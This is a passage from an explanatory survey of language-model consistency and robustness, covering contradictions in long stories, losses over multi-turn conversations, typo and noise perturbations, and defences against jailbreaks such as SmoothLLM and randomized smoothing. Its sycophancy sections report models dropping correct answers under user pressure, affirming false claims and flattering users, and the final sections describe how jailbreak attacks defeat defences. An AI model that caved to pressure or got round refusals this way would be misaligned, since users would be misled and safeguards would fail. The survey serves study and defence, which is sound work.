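| | Average words per story | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
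| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

o4-mini found an average of 0.09 contradictions per story for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. This average means that o4-mini found contradictions in at most 9% of GPT-5's stories.

The count measures self-contradiction imperfectly. It also includes clashes with general knowledge, such as a lady in Victorian London taking out an iPhone. A name that changes between two documents could be a deliberate plot twist, and o4-mini may also have missed some real contradictions.

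The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. If every pair of statements in a story were equally likely to conflict, doubling the length would produce about four times as many contradictions, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements. Proportional growth is more consistent with each sentence having the same small risk of introducing a contradiction. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a writing system that stores a story's facts and checks new passages against them, reports that some models even had a lower rate of contradictions in stories four times as long.

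The errors tended to appear around the middle of a story. This is also evidence against simple forgetting, because a model that steadily lost track of its earlier statements should do worst near the end. Most of the errors concerned factual details or the order of events.

Li and colleagues found a warning sign in the probabilities of two open-weight Qwen3 models. They measured how uncertain a model was about each token by its entropy,

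H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each candidate token. Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits. Entropy was higher in passages with contradictions than in the stories as a whole. This fits the Lindwerth example, where the risk came from a date the model was not sure of. But names and numbers are harder to predict than most words and also easier to contradict, so uncertainty may not be the cause.

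### Losing the thread over many turns

In a conversation, users often give information a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tests whether this changes the result. In one problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

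In the conversational version, a simulated user first asked how long it would take before Jay was ready, then revealed the other details one per turn. If the detail about melting comes last, a model that answers too early will give the wrong answer, three hours. The final answer should be the same however the user divides up the information, which is a form of invariance, so the model must then contradict its earlier reply.

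The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, with ten runs of each instruction. Scores were 39% lower on average when the information arrived over several turns. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Scores fell in the conversations even though each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, which favored the models.

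Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into two parts, aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, or roughly its score in a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. So most of the models could still solve the problems in conversation, but whether they did varied greatly from run to run.

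Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the whole instruction at once, but it barely helped in conversation, where unreliability remained at about 30 points. This is probably because a small difference in an early reply can grow as later turns build on it.

The researchers traced the failures to several behaviors. Models filled in missing details with assumptions, answered too soon, and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. They gave the first and last turns more weight than the middle ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined in performance about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model could later confuse with what the user had asked for.

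Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that the models misread what the user wants. The small fall in aptitude is compatible with this, but misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the list of details at the start, 76.6 when the same list came at the end of a conversation, and 59.1 without the list. The user's request was equally clear whether the list came at the start or the end, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score.

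Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even frontier models still show the gap. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse over several turns, and a high score on complete instructions did not guarantee a small loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts. Giving the models relevant documents improved their answers but did not close the gap.

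Results from real conversations are harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used patients' actual questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 two turns later, then stayed at around 60. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, and this effect can't be separated from that of the earlier conversation without also asking the same questions on their own.

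### Giving way to the user

A user can also make a model contradict itself by disagreeing with it. UNESCO and University College London presented a report on this, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News article, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented made-up evidence. Every model changed its answers at least some of the time, and some denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

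About 80% of the answers that changed did so as soon as the user disagreed, so the fabricated evidence was seldom needed. This percentage leaves out answers that never changed, so it does not measure how often models abandon correct answers when a user objects. For example, it would be the same if only 100 out of 1,000 answers had changed, 80 of them at the first objection.

The University of Arizona's *Study* describes longer conversations with seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. When users kept repeating false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation, so the advice a user got would depend on when they stopped asking. The researchers call this failure "reverberation".

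DeepSeek-R1 seemed the most easily persuaded by argument, but mainly because it often replied with sarcasm, which the researchers could not interpret reliably. It was also one of four models that corrected every error when given a second chance. A model that changes any answer on request would correct many of its errors too, so judging this result requires knowing how often the same request made a model abandon a correct answer.

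### When is a change of answer justified?

Even a bare objection can be evidence. Suppose users object to 20% of a model's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the objection = odds before × (0.2 / 0.6)

where the odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. For an answer that was 95% likely to be right, the odds fall from 19 to about 6.3, so it is still 86% likely to be right and the model should keep it. For an answer that was 60% likely to be right, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5. It is now only 33% likely to be right, and the model should at least reconsider. If the user repeats the objection without adding anything, the odds should hardly move again, because someone who objected once will probably object again whether or not they are right.

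An experiment can separate justified revision from caving in by challenging wrong answers as well as right ones. In this invented example, the user suggests a different answer each time:

| | Gives up a right answer for a wrong suggestion | Gives up a wrong answer for a right suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Model B | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Model C | 5% | 80% | 75 points |

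Model A gives in to suggestions and Model B resists them, while only Model C's response depends on whether the suggestion is good. An experiment that challenges only correct answers, as the climate study did, fills in only the first column and can't distinguish B from C. Developers who train against sycophancy risk the same confusion if they measure only how often a model keeps its answer.

*Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with 17 models and medical questions. After first declining to choose an answer, models accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rates, as high as 50%, which the researchers call "blind switching". This is the pattern of Model A, although these models were giving up an abstention rather than an answer.

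Some answers would change without any objection, because of run-to-run variation. A control group in which the user only asks the model to answer again would show how many. Testers could also keep the user's tone the same but include a sound argument in half the objections and an unsound one in the other half. Finally, they could ask the question again in a new session without the objection, which is similar in purpose to the neutral questions in MASK. If the original answer returns, the objection affected only that conversation.

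### Changes of persona during a conversation

A model's persona, meaning the character and values it presents, can also change during a conversation. Sometimes it should, such as when a user asks for a more formal tone. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven older models a standard personality test of 120 statements, such as "Worry about things". The models rated how well each statement described them. In one condition, each statement came in a separate session, while in the other, the earlier statements and ratings stayed in the context.

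Keeping the conversation history generally made repeated tests agree more. When the researchers reworded the answer options, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same rating in all three versions for 12% of statements without the history and 70% with it. But the history also moved the personality scores away from those measured in separate sessions, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. A tester who checked only whether repeated tests agreed would see an improvement and miss this shift. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the results depended heavily on the order of the questions, so a model's first few ratings could influence the personality it showed later.

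Evidence from newer models is less direct. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests for undesirable behaviour towards users, including flattery. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening turns but 11th and 14th when continuing longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and spoke as if they were human far more often. However, the conversations were real ones, and the models may not have written the earlier replies. They may have been adopting another assistant's manner, which would make their replies consistent with the conversation but not with their own usual behaviour.

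Drift can level off. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) cites work from 2025 that measured, at each turn, how far a model's output distribution had moved from one that still served the original goal. The distance settled at a stable level.

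## How is consistency related to robustness?

A long conversation, a typing error or a page of irrelevant text can lead a model away from a correct answer. Robustness to such perturbations requires the model's behaviour to stay acceptable, whereas consistency requires only that its answers agree. Researchers often use "robustness" for both. For example, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, call a model robust on a question if it gives equivalent answers to all versions of that question, even if those answers are wrong.

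### Average case and worst case

Robustness depends on which perturbations the tester allows. Let V(x) be the set of allowed versions of a question x, including x itself, and let y be the correct answer, which must be the same for every version. For example, if x is "Which sea does the Danube flow into?", V(x) might contain x and every version of it with one mistyped letter.

Average-case accuracy is the probability that the model answers correctly when someone picks a question and one of its allowed versions at random. Robust accuracy, the worst-case measure, is the share of questions for which

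f(x′) = y for every x′ in V(x)

where f(x′) is the model's answer to version x′. When the allowed versions are paraphrases, this is accuracy on every wording, which Faghih and colleagues found to be well below the average over wordings.

Someone who asks a question once mainly cares about the model's average performance across wordings of that question. Worst-case performance matters more to a company whose users will together type almost every wording, and to anyone facing an attacker who is looking for a wording that fails.

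The chance that a model changes its answer at least once grows with the number of variants of a question. If each of 24 variants independently has a 2% chance of changing the answer, the answer stays the same across all 24 with probability 0.98²⁴, or about 62%.

If changes aren't independent across variants, the average change rate doesn't determine the worst case. Suppose each of 24 variants changes 2% of answers. If the same questions are affected every time, 98% of answers stay the same on all variants. If every change falls on a different question, 24 × 2% = 48% of answers change on some variant and only 52% stay the same.

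Language models' errors tend to cluster on the same inputs. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave nine open-weight models 24 versions of each prompt, varying the wording, the worked examples and the temperature, or adding random strings. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and every model scored between 95% and 97%. If errors were independent, a model would have given the same label in all 24 versions for only 33–54% of the reviews. The models actually did so for 81–94%, so the changes were concentrated in a minority of reviews.

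### Accuracy, consistency and robustness on 100 questions

A simple equation connects these measures. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used it to develop TRADES, a method for training image classifiers to withstand tiny changes to an image. It applies equally well to text:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Robust error is the share of questions that the model gets wrong in at least one allowed version. Ordinary error is the share it gets wrong in their original form. Boundary error is the share it gets right in their original form but wrong after at least one allowed change. The name comes from the idea that an input can lie so close to the boundary between two answers that a small change moves it across.

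The equation holds because the original question is one of the allowed versions. If a model gets any version wrong, either it got the original wrong or it got the original right and a variant wrong. Both can't be true of the same question, so the two shares add up to the share of questions where the model gets at least one version wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with several variants:

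| Questions | Original | Variants | Accurate on original | Robust | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right | All right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Right | At least one wrong | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | Wrong | Same wrong answer every time | No | No | Yes |
| 12 | Wrong | Answer changes | No | No | No |
| **Total** | | | **80%** | **70%** | **78%** |

Robust error is 30%, made up of 20% ordinary error and 10% boundary error.

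If a question has one right answer, a model that answers the original version correctly and stays consistent across other versions is robust on that question. Consistency alone is not enough, since a model that gave the same reply to every question would be perfectly consistent.

A model's accuracy and consistency alone don't determine its robust accuracy. With 80% accuracy and 78% consistency, the share of questions with answers that are both right and stable is between 58% (80 + 78 − 100) and 78%. The exact figure, 70% in the example, depends on how many of the stable answers are wrong.

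Raising consistency may therefore not improve robustness. Suppose the model starts giving the same wrong answer to every variant of each of the 12 questions in the last row. Its consistency rises from 78% to 90%, but its robust accuracy stays at 70%. If it instead starts answering every variant of the 10 questions in the second row correctly, its consistency rises only to 88%, but its robust accuracy rises to 80%. A developer who chose between these two models by consistency would pick the less robust one.

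Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an extreme example in which the most robust classifier always gives the same answer. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into narrow strips whose correct labels alternate between "positive" and "negative". An allowed change can move a number by the width of one strip. A perfect classifier has no ordinary error, but every input has an allowed change that flips the classifier's answer, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% error on both measures.

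In the example, moving a number into the next strip changes its correct label, so the perfect classifier is right to change its answer. Under the definition, that answer counts as an error because it is still compared with the original number's label. Someone would make the same mistake with text by treating "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Danube shorter than the Rhine?" as versions of the same question.

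TRADES trains a classifier with a two-part objective. The first part rewards correct answers on the original images. The second penalises any difference between the output for an original image and the output for its most damaging allowed version, without checking whether either output is correct. On a standard set of small photographs, giving the second part more weight raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. In the example with the strips, putting nearly all the weight on the second part leads to the constant answer.

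### Meaningless text before a question

Accuracy can stay the same under a perturbation while many individual answers change, as happened when researchers reworded questions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) looked for the same effect by putting a long stretch of nonsense before the question and leaving the question itself unchanged.

The nonsense was random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", with common English words filtered out. The researchers made ten such texts of 10,000 tokens each. They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). Eight models answered each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after the nonsense, twice with each text. The models answered without reasoning first, or with the lowest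 reasoning setting if reasoning could not be turned off.

For each question i, the change in performance is

Δᵢ = (share correct with the nonsense) − (share correct without it)

The average of Δᵢ is the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel out, so the researchers added two measures. Instability is the average of |Δᵢ|, the size of the change regardless of direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop on the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

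Suppose a test has ten questions. Nonsense lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 30% on one question, raises it from 20% to 80% on another, and has no effect on the other eight. Overall accuracy doesn't change. Instability is (60 + 60) / 10 = 12 points, and worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

Random sampling would produce some instability even if the nonsense had no effect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average through chance alone. Looking only at the worst tenth of questions exaggerates this, because some questions are in that group only by chance.

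To correct for this, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang simulated 1,000 experiments using only the answers given without nonsense. In each, they drew answers at random, treated some as if nonsense had come first, and calculated both measures. They then subtracted each measure's average from the real result. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, subtracting 10.6 points of noise reduced the worst-tail degradation from 20.6 points to 10.0.

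They also checked the correction by using half of the answers to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the drop. This nearly always gave a slightly larger drop, such as 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, so the correction does not seem to exaggerate the problem.

These are the corrected results for MMLU-Pro:

| | Accuracy without nonsense (%) | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
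|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy did not change, but its chance of a right answer fell by about 20 points on the worst tenth of questions. Mistral Large 3 lost less than 4 points overall but 47 on its worst tenth. It lost even more on the worst tenth of SimpleQA (51.6 points) and GPQA (53.2 points). GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that used no reasoning, losing at most 12.2 points on the worst tenth of any benchmark.

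Nonsense sometimes improved accuracy, so high instability does not always mean that a model did worse. The highest instability, 13.6 points, was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, where nonsense raised accuracy by 8.5 points. Low instability can also be misleading. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0 points, but it originally answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall much.

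GPT-5.4's answers to two questions show how such changes can happen. For the first, the model had to compute 22 / 2 + 9 and choose from a list of options. After the nonsense, it answered 19. Without the nonsense, it also chose 19 at first, but corrected itself to 20 while explaining the choice. For the second, it had to choose which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. It chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the nonsense, but correctly chose E with it.

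These measures leave out some inconsistency. They do not count a switch from one wrong answer to another. Worst-tail degradation picks out the worst questions but averages over the ten nonsense texts for each, so it is not a worst-case measure in the earlier sense. If one text lowers the chance of a right answer by 40 points and another raises it by 40, the two changes cancel out.

### Which answers change

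Which questions are fragile depends largely on the model. The correlation between the changes in different models averaged 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, the worst-affected questions for any two models overlapped only slightly more than random selections would.

Noisy measurements could hide a real correlation between models, so the researchers split each model's answers in half. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average. They calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. Each model therefore seems to have its own set of fragile questions, so a list compiled with one model would be of little use for testing another.

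Results on ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than results on clear ones. The model's uncertainty predicted changes better. Results tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong without the nonsense. But the correlation was modest (0.21), and uncertainty did not predict whether results would improve or get worse.

Natural text had similar effects. Random web pages, random tokens from many languages and a conversation in which GPT-5.4 had already answered 20 unrelated questions all caused instability, and the conversation caused the most. This matters for ordinary use, where a new question often follows several unrelated ones.

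Even ten tokens of nonsense changed some answers. Longer texts generally had larger effects, though GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. Length also affected which questions had changed answers. For GPT-5.4, the changes after 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those after 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those after 10,000. A test with a short irrelevant sentence therefore poorly predicts the effect of a long document.

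Reasoning reduced worst-tail degradation. A low reasoning setting brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5, but raising the setting from medium to high gave no further reduction in either model. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA, where most errors are wrongly recalled facts, the same instruction cut it only from 11.8 to 7.6. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length, it made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

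Some training made models both more accurate and less stable. After Google trained Gemma 4 12B to follow instructions, its MMLU score rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

Answers also change in both directions when researchers edit the question itself. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports that successive symbolic edits to logic problems barely affected average accuracy, even though individual answers kept switching between right and wrong.

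### Typing errors

Typing errors often do lower average accuracy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in 10% of the words in each question. They either replaced a letter with a neighbouring key, which turns "reason" into "reaspn", or swapped two adjacent letters, which turns "problem" into "porblem". The table gives averages over four benchmarks of reading, common sense and school mathematics:

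| % correct | Original | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" also made the prompts longer but had almost no effect on the four small open-weight models in the study.

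Misspelt words differ from familiar ones mainly in their tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelt one usually splits into several unusual fragments. Zhu and colleagues found that these fragments draw a large share of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens when computing its output. Reducing Llama 3.1 8B's attention to unusual tokens made its answers worse, which suggests that the model relies on the fragments to identify the intended word.

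Breaking words into fragments does not always cause errors. In a small test with Llama 3.3 70B, simulated scanning errors broke up more words than swapping letters did but left accuracy almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fragments do harm mainly when the model has rarely seen them.

Reasoning seemed to make GPT-5.4 more vulnerable to typing errors, although it had protected the same model against nonsense text. This may be because irrelevant text leaves the question intact, so a model can return to it, whereas a misread word can cause errors in every later step. But the researchers tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two settings may partly be due to chance.

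Some of these errors also change the question. Swapping the digits of "48" gives "84", which can change the answer to a problem. On school mathematics problems that the small models had originally solved, swaps within a number made them fail 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps. A model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong, much like the perfect classifier in the example with the strips. A model that notices a strange number and asks what the user meant would also be marked wrong, although its reply might be the most useful one.

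The number problem also limits spelling checkers, because "84" is not misspelt. Correcting ordinary words gave mixed results. A spelling checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy in one condition and lowered accuracy further in another. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to repair the text before answering recovered half the lost accuracy on one set of mathematics problems. But on questions about a passage, the same request reduced accuracy from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the answers depended on.

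More realistic typing errors may do less damage. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a program that imitates human typing mistakes on the keyboards of 12 languages and leaves numbers unchanged. With errors in 10% of words, instruction-trained models with 1 to 13 billion parameters lost roughly 4–10% of their original scores. The smallest Gemma 3 model lost 9.9% and the largest in the study lost 3.7%. Scores fell more in mathematics than in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

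The type of error had a large effect on accuracy. When 40% of words contained an error, one Gemma 3 model scored 42.7% on mathematics problems with the realistic errors, but only 26.0% with errors that ignored the layout of the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are more accurate with human mistakes because their training data contained similar ones. Tests of how well a chatbot will serve ordinary users should therefore copy the mistakes people make.

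### Stray spaces and other scripts

Models do not always make more errors when a text is more damaged. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words ("international" might become "int er nation al"), as can happen when software extracts text from a PDF. They then gave models two versions of a long document and asked which lines were missing from one.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst when a moderate share of the gaps between letters contained a space, and partly recovered when a space separated every letter. Tong and colleagues suggest that models process normal text as words and fully spaced text as letters, and that neither approach works well on a mixture. The drop in performance at moderate spacing was smaller on contracts and mathematics texts when spaces could appear only after the first letter of each word, which supports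 this explanation.

Results were worst at intermediate levels of damage, so a tester who tried only clean text and the most damaged version would miss the worst case. Letting GPT-5.2 reason improved its results at every level of damage but did not remove this dip. However, the task was unusually demanding because the model had to reproduce each missing line exactly. On single school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed close to their best scores at every level, while Gemini 3.0 Flash still did worst at intermediate levels.

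Results for English may not hold for other languages. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, errors in 10% of words left the Gemma 3 models' average English score slightly higher, but reduced their Bengali score by 10.6% and their Russian score by 11.9%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most studies of typing errors have focused on English and paid little attention to mistakes specific to Japanese.

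Korean is different again because its writing system combines letters into blocks that each stand for a syllable. One wrong letter can turn a block into another valid syllable or leave a letter outside any block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that increasing model size alone did not overcome models' vulnerability to such typos.

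## Does consistency protect against adversarial inputs?

Typing errors are accidental, so a tester can estimate how much harm they do from a random sample. An adversarial input, by contrast, is one that someone has chosen to make the model fail. If a model fails on one wording in a million, a test of 10,000 random wordings has only a 1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker may find one quickly.

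Random tests estimate the share of inputs that make a model fail, but that share is a poor guide to how long an attacker will take to find one. An attacker who can tell when a change has brought the model closer to failing doesn't have to guess at random. For example, a lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so guessing takes about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 tries are always enough.

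Rare failures also matter without an attacker, since a one-in-a-million failure will happen about 1,000 times in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts are less informative when someone deliberately looks for unusual inputs.

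### From image classifiers to chatbots

Biggio and colleagues (2013) and Szegedy and colleagues (2014) were among the first to study this problem in image classifiers. An attacker can usually make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that researchers proposed many defences, but most failed against stronger attacks. A model that withstands one attack may therefore still fail under another.

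The equivalent for a chatbot is a jailbreak, an input that leads a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, and in 2023 researchers automated the search for them. New defences and new attacks have followed each other since.

Run-to-run inconsistency helps an attacker because anyone can repeat a request and one success may be enough. Consistency would help here only if the model consistently refused. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B received 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. It refused 83% of the time, but its decision changed at least once on 32% of the requests, or 27% with a different model as the judge.

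### Voting over altered copies

Some attacks depend on an exact string of characters. Small random changes may then break the attack but leave an ordinary request readable. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a defence based on this idea:

1. Software makes several copies of the prompt and changes some characters at random in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A classifier judges whether each answer is a jailbreak, and the software takes a vote.
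4. The user receives one of the answers that agree with the majority.

Suppose each copy stops the attack with probability α, independently of the others. The probability that most of N copies stop it, when N is odd, is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where the sum runs over every t greater than N/2, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies, α = 0.8 gives 94%, but α = 0.4 gives only 32%. Voting makes the more common outcome more likely, so it helps only if the model refuses most of the copies.

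The original guarantee for SmoothLLM assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two older models with 7 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but their success rate never reached zero. One fitted curve gave a success rate of 9.7% after ten changes and levelled off at about 4.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore proposed a guarantee that allows for a small probability that the attack succeeds.

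An average attack success rate of 10% doesn't show whether voting will help. If every attack succeeds on 10% of randomly changed copies of its input, a majority vote over five copies stops 99% of them. If one attack in ten succeeds on every copy and the rest always fail, voting stops none of the successful ones. An attacker who can try many inputs would keep the ones that still work after the random changes.

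### A guarantee for images

For images, voting comes with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen and colleagues add random noise from a normal distribution (a bell curve) to every pixel. The network classifies many noisy copies, and the most frequent category becomes the answer. This method is called randomized smoothing. If the most frequent category has probability p_A, the runner-up has probability p_B and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change to the image smaller than

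R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the answer. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, this gives

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.64 could alter one pixel by 64% of the full range, or 100 pixels by 6.4% each.

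The proof compares the noisy copies of the original image with those of the altered one. If the alteration is small relative to the noise, the two sets of copies overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. When there are only two categories, a change of size d cannot push the winner's share below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of size 0.5 leaves the winner with at least 61% of the vote, and the limit reaches 50% at 0.64.

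More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave a correct and certified answer on 49% of images. The best classifier for a radius of 3.0 used four times as much noise and did so on 12%. Its ordinary accuracy was also lower, at 44% compared with 67%.

The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the underlying network. A network that classifies 90% of noisy copies correctly may still fail on a tiny change that an attacker has chosen. Consistency under random noise gives protection here only because the software takes a vote. Even then, the guarantee is about stability, and a wrong answer can have as large a radius as a right one. (Certified accuracy counts only the right ones.)

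### Why the guarantee is weaker for text

Noise can make a pixel 3% brighter, but Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* that this kind of noise is not well defined for tokens. Defences for text instead replace or hide tokens at random and measure an attack by the number of tokens it changes.

Suppose a harmful request has 20 words and each copy keeps a random five. If an attacker changes one word, 75% of the copies will not contain it, so the change can affect at most 25% of the votes. If the model originally refused 90% of the copies, it must still refuse at least 65%. Two changed words could affect about 45% of the votes and reduce the refusals to about 45%, which is less than a majority, so the guarantee covers only one changed word.

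Cheng and colleagues' condition appears too lenient. It requires only that the original share of refusals (90%) exceed the share of copies that contain a changed word (87%), so it would certify this request against six changed words even though an attacker could reduce the share of refusals to 3%. Their certified radii are therefore probably too large. Their experiments, in which the success rate of automated attacks on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, don't depend on this condition.

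Noise can also destroy the meaning of a request before it gives much protection. Few people could understand a request from five of its 20 words, so Cheng and colleagues trained the model to infer the intent from fragments. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead proposes changing the request in ways that preserve its meaning, and *CluCERT* (2025) replaces words with similar ones.

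The certified radii for text remain small, and an ordinary paraphrase can easily change more tokens than they cover. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to detect harmful requests and replaced tokens at random before each vote. They could certify its decisions against changes to an average of only 2.02 tokens. For a detector based on Llama 3 8B, the average was 6.41 tokens, assuming the attacker could change only a section at the end.

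Without a certificate, the results of an attack can be misleading. Chen, Wei and colleagues used an automated attack that defeated nearly every defence that didn't use randomness. Models protected by defences that altered the input at random still refused 62–88% of the requests. The researchers doubt that these defences are so robust, because the attacker could add 20 tokens, which is enough to change the meaning of a request. Randomness may only have made the failures harder to find.

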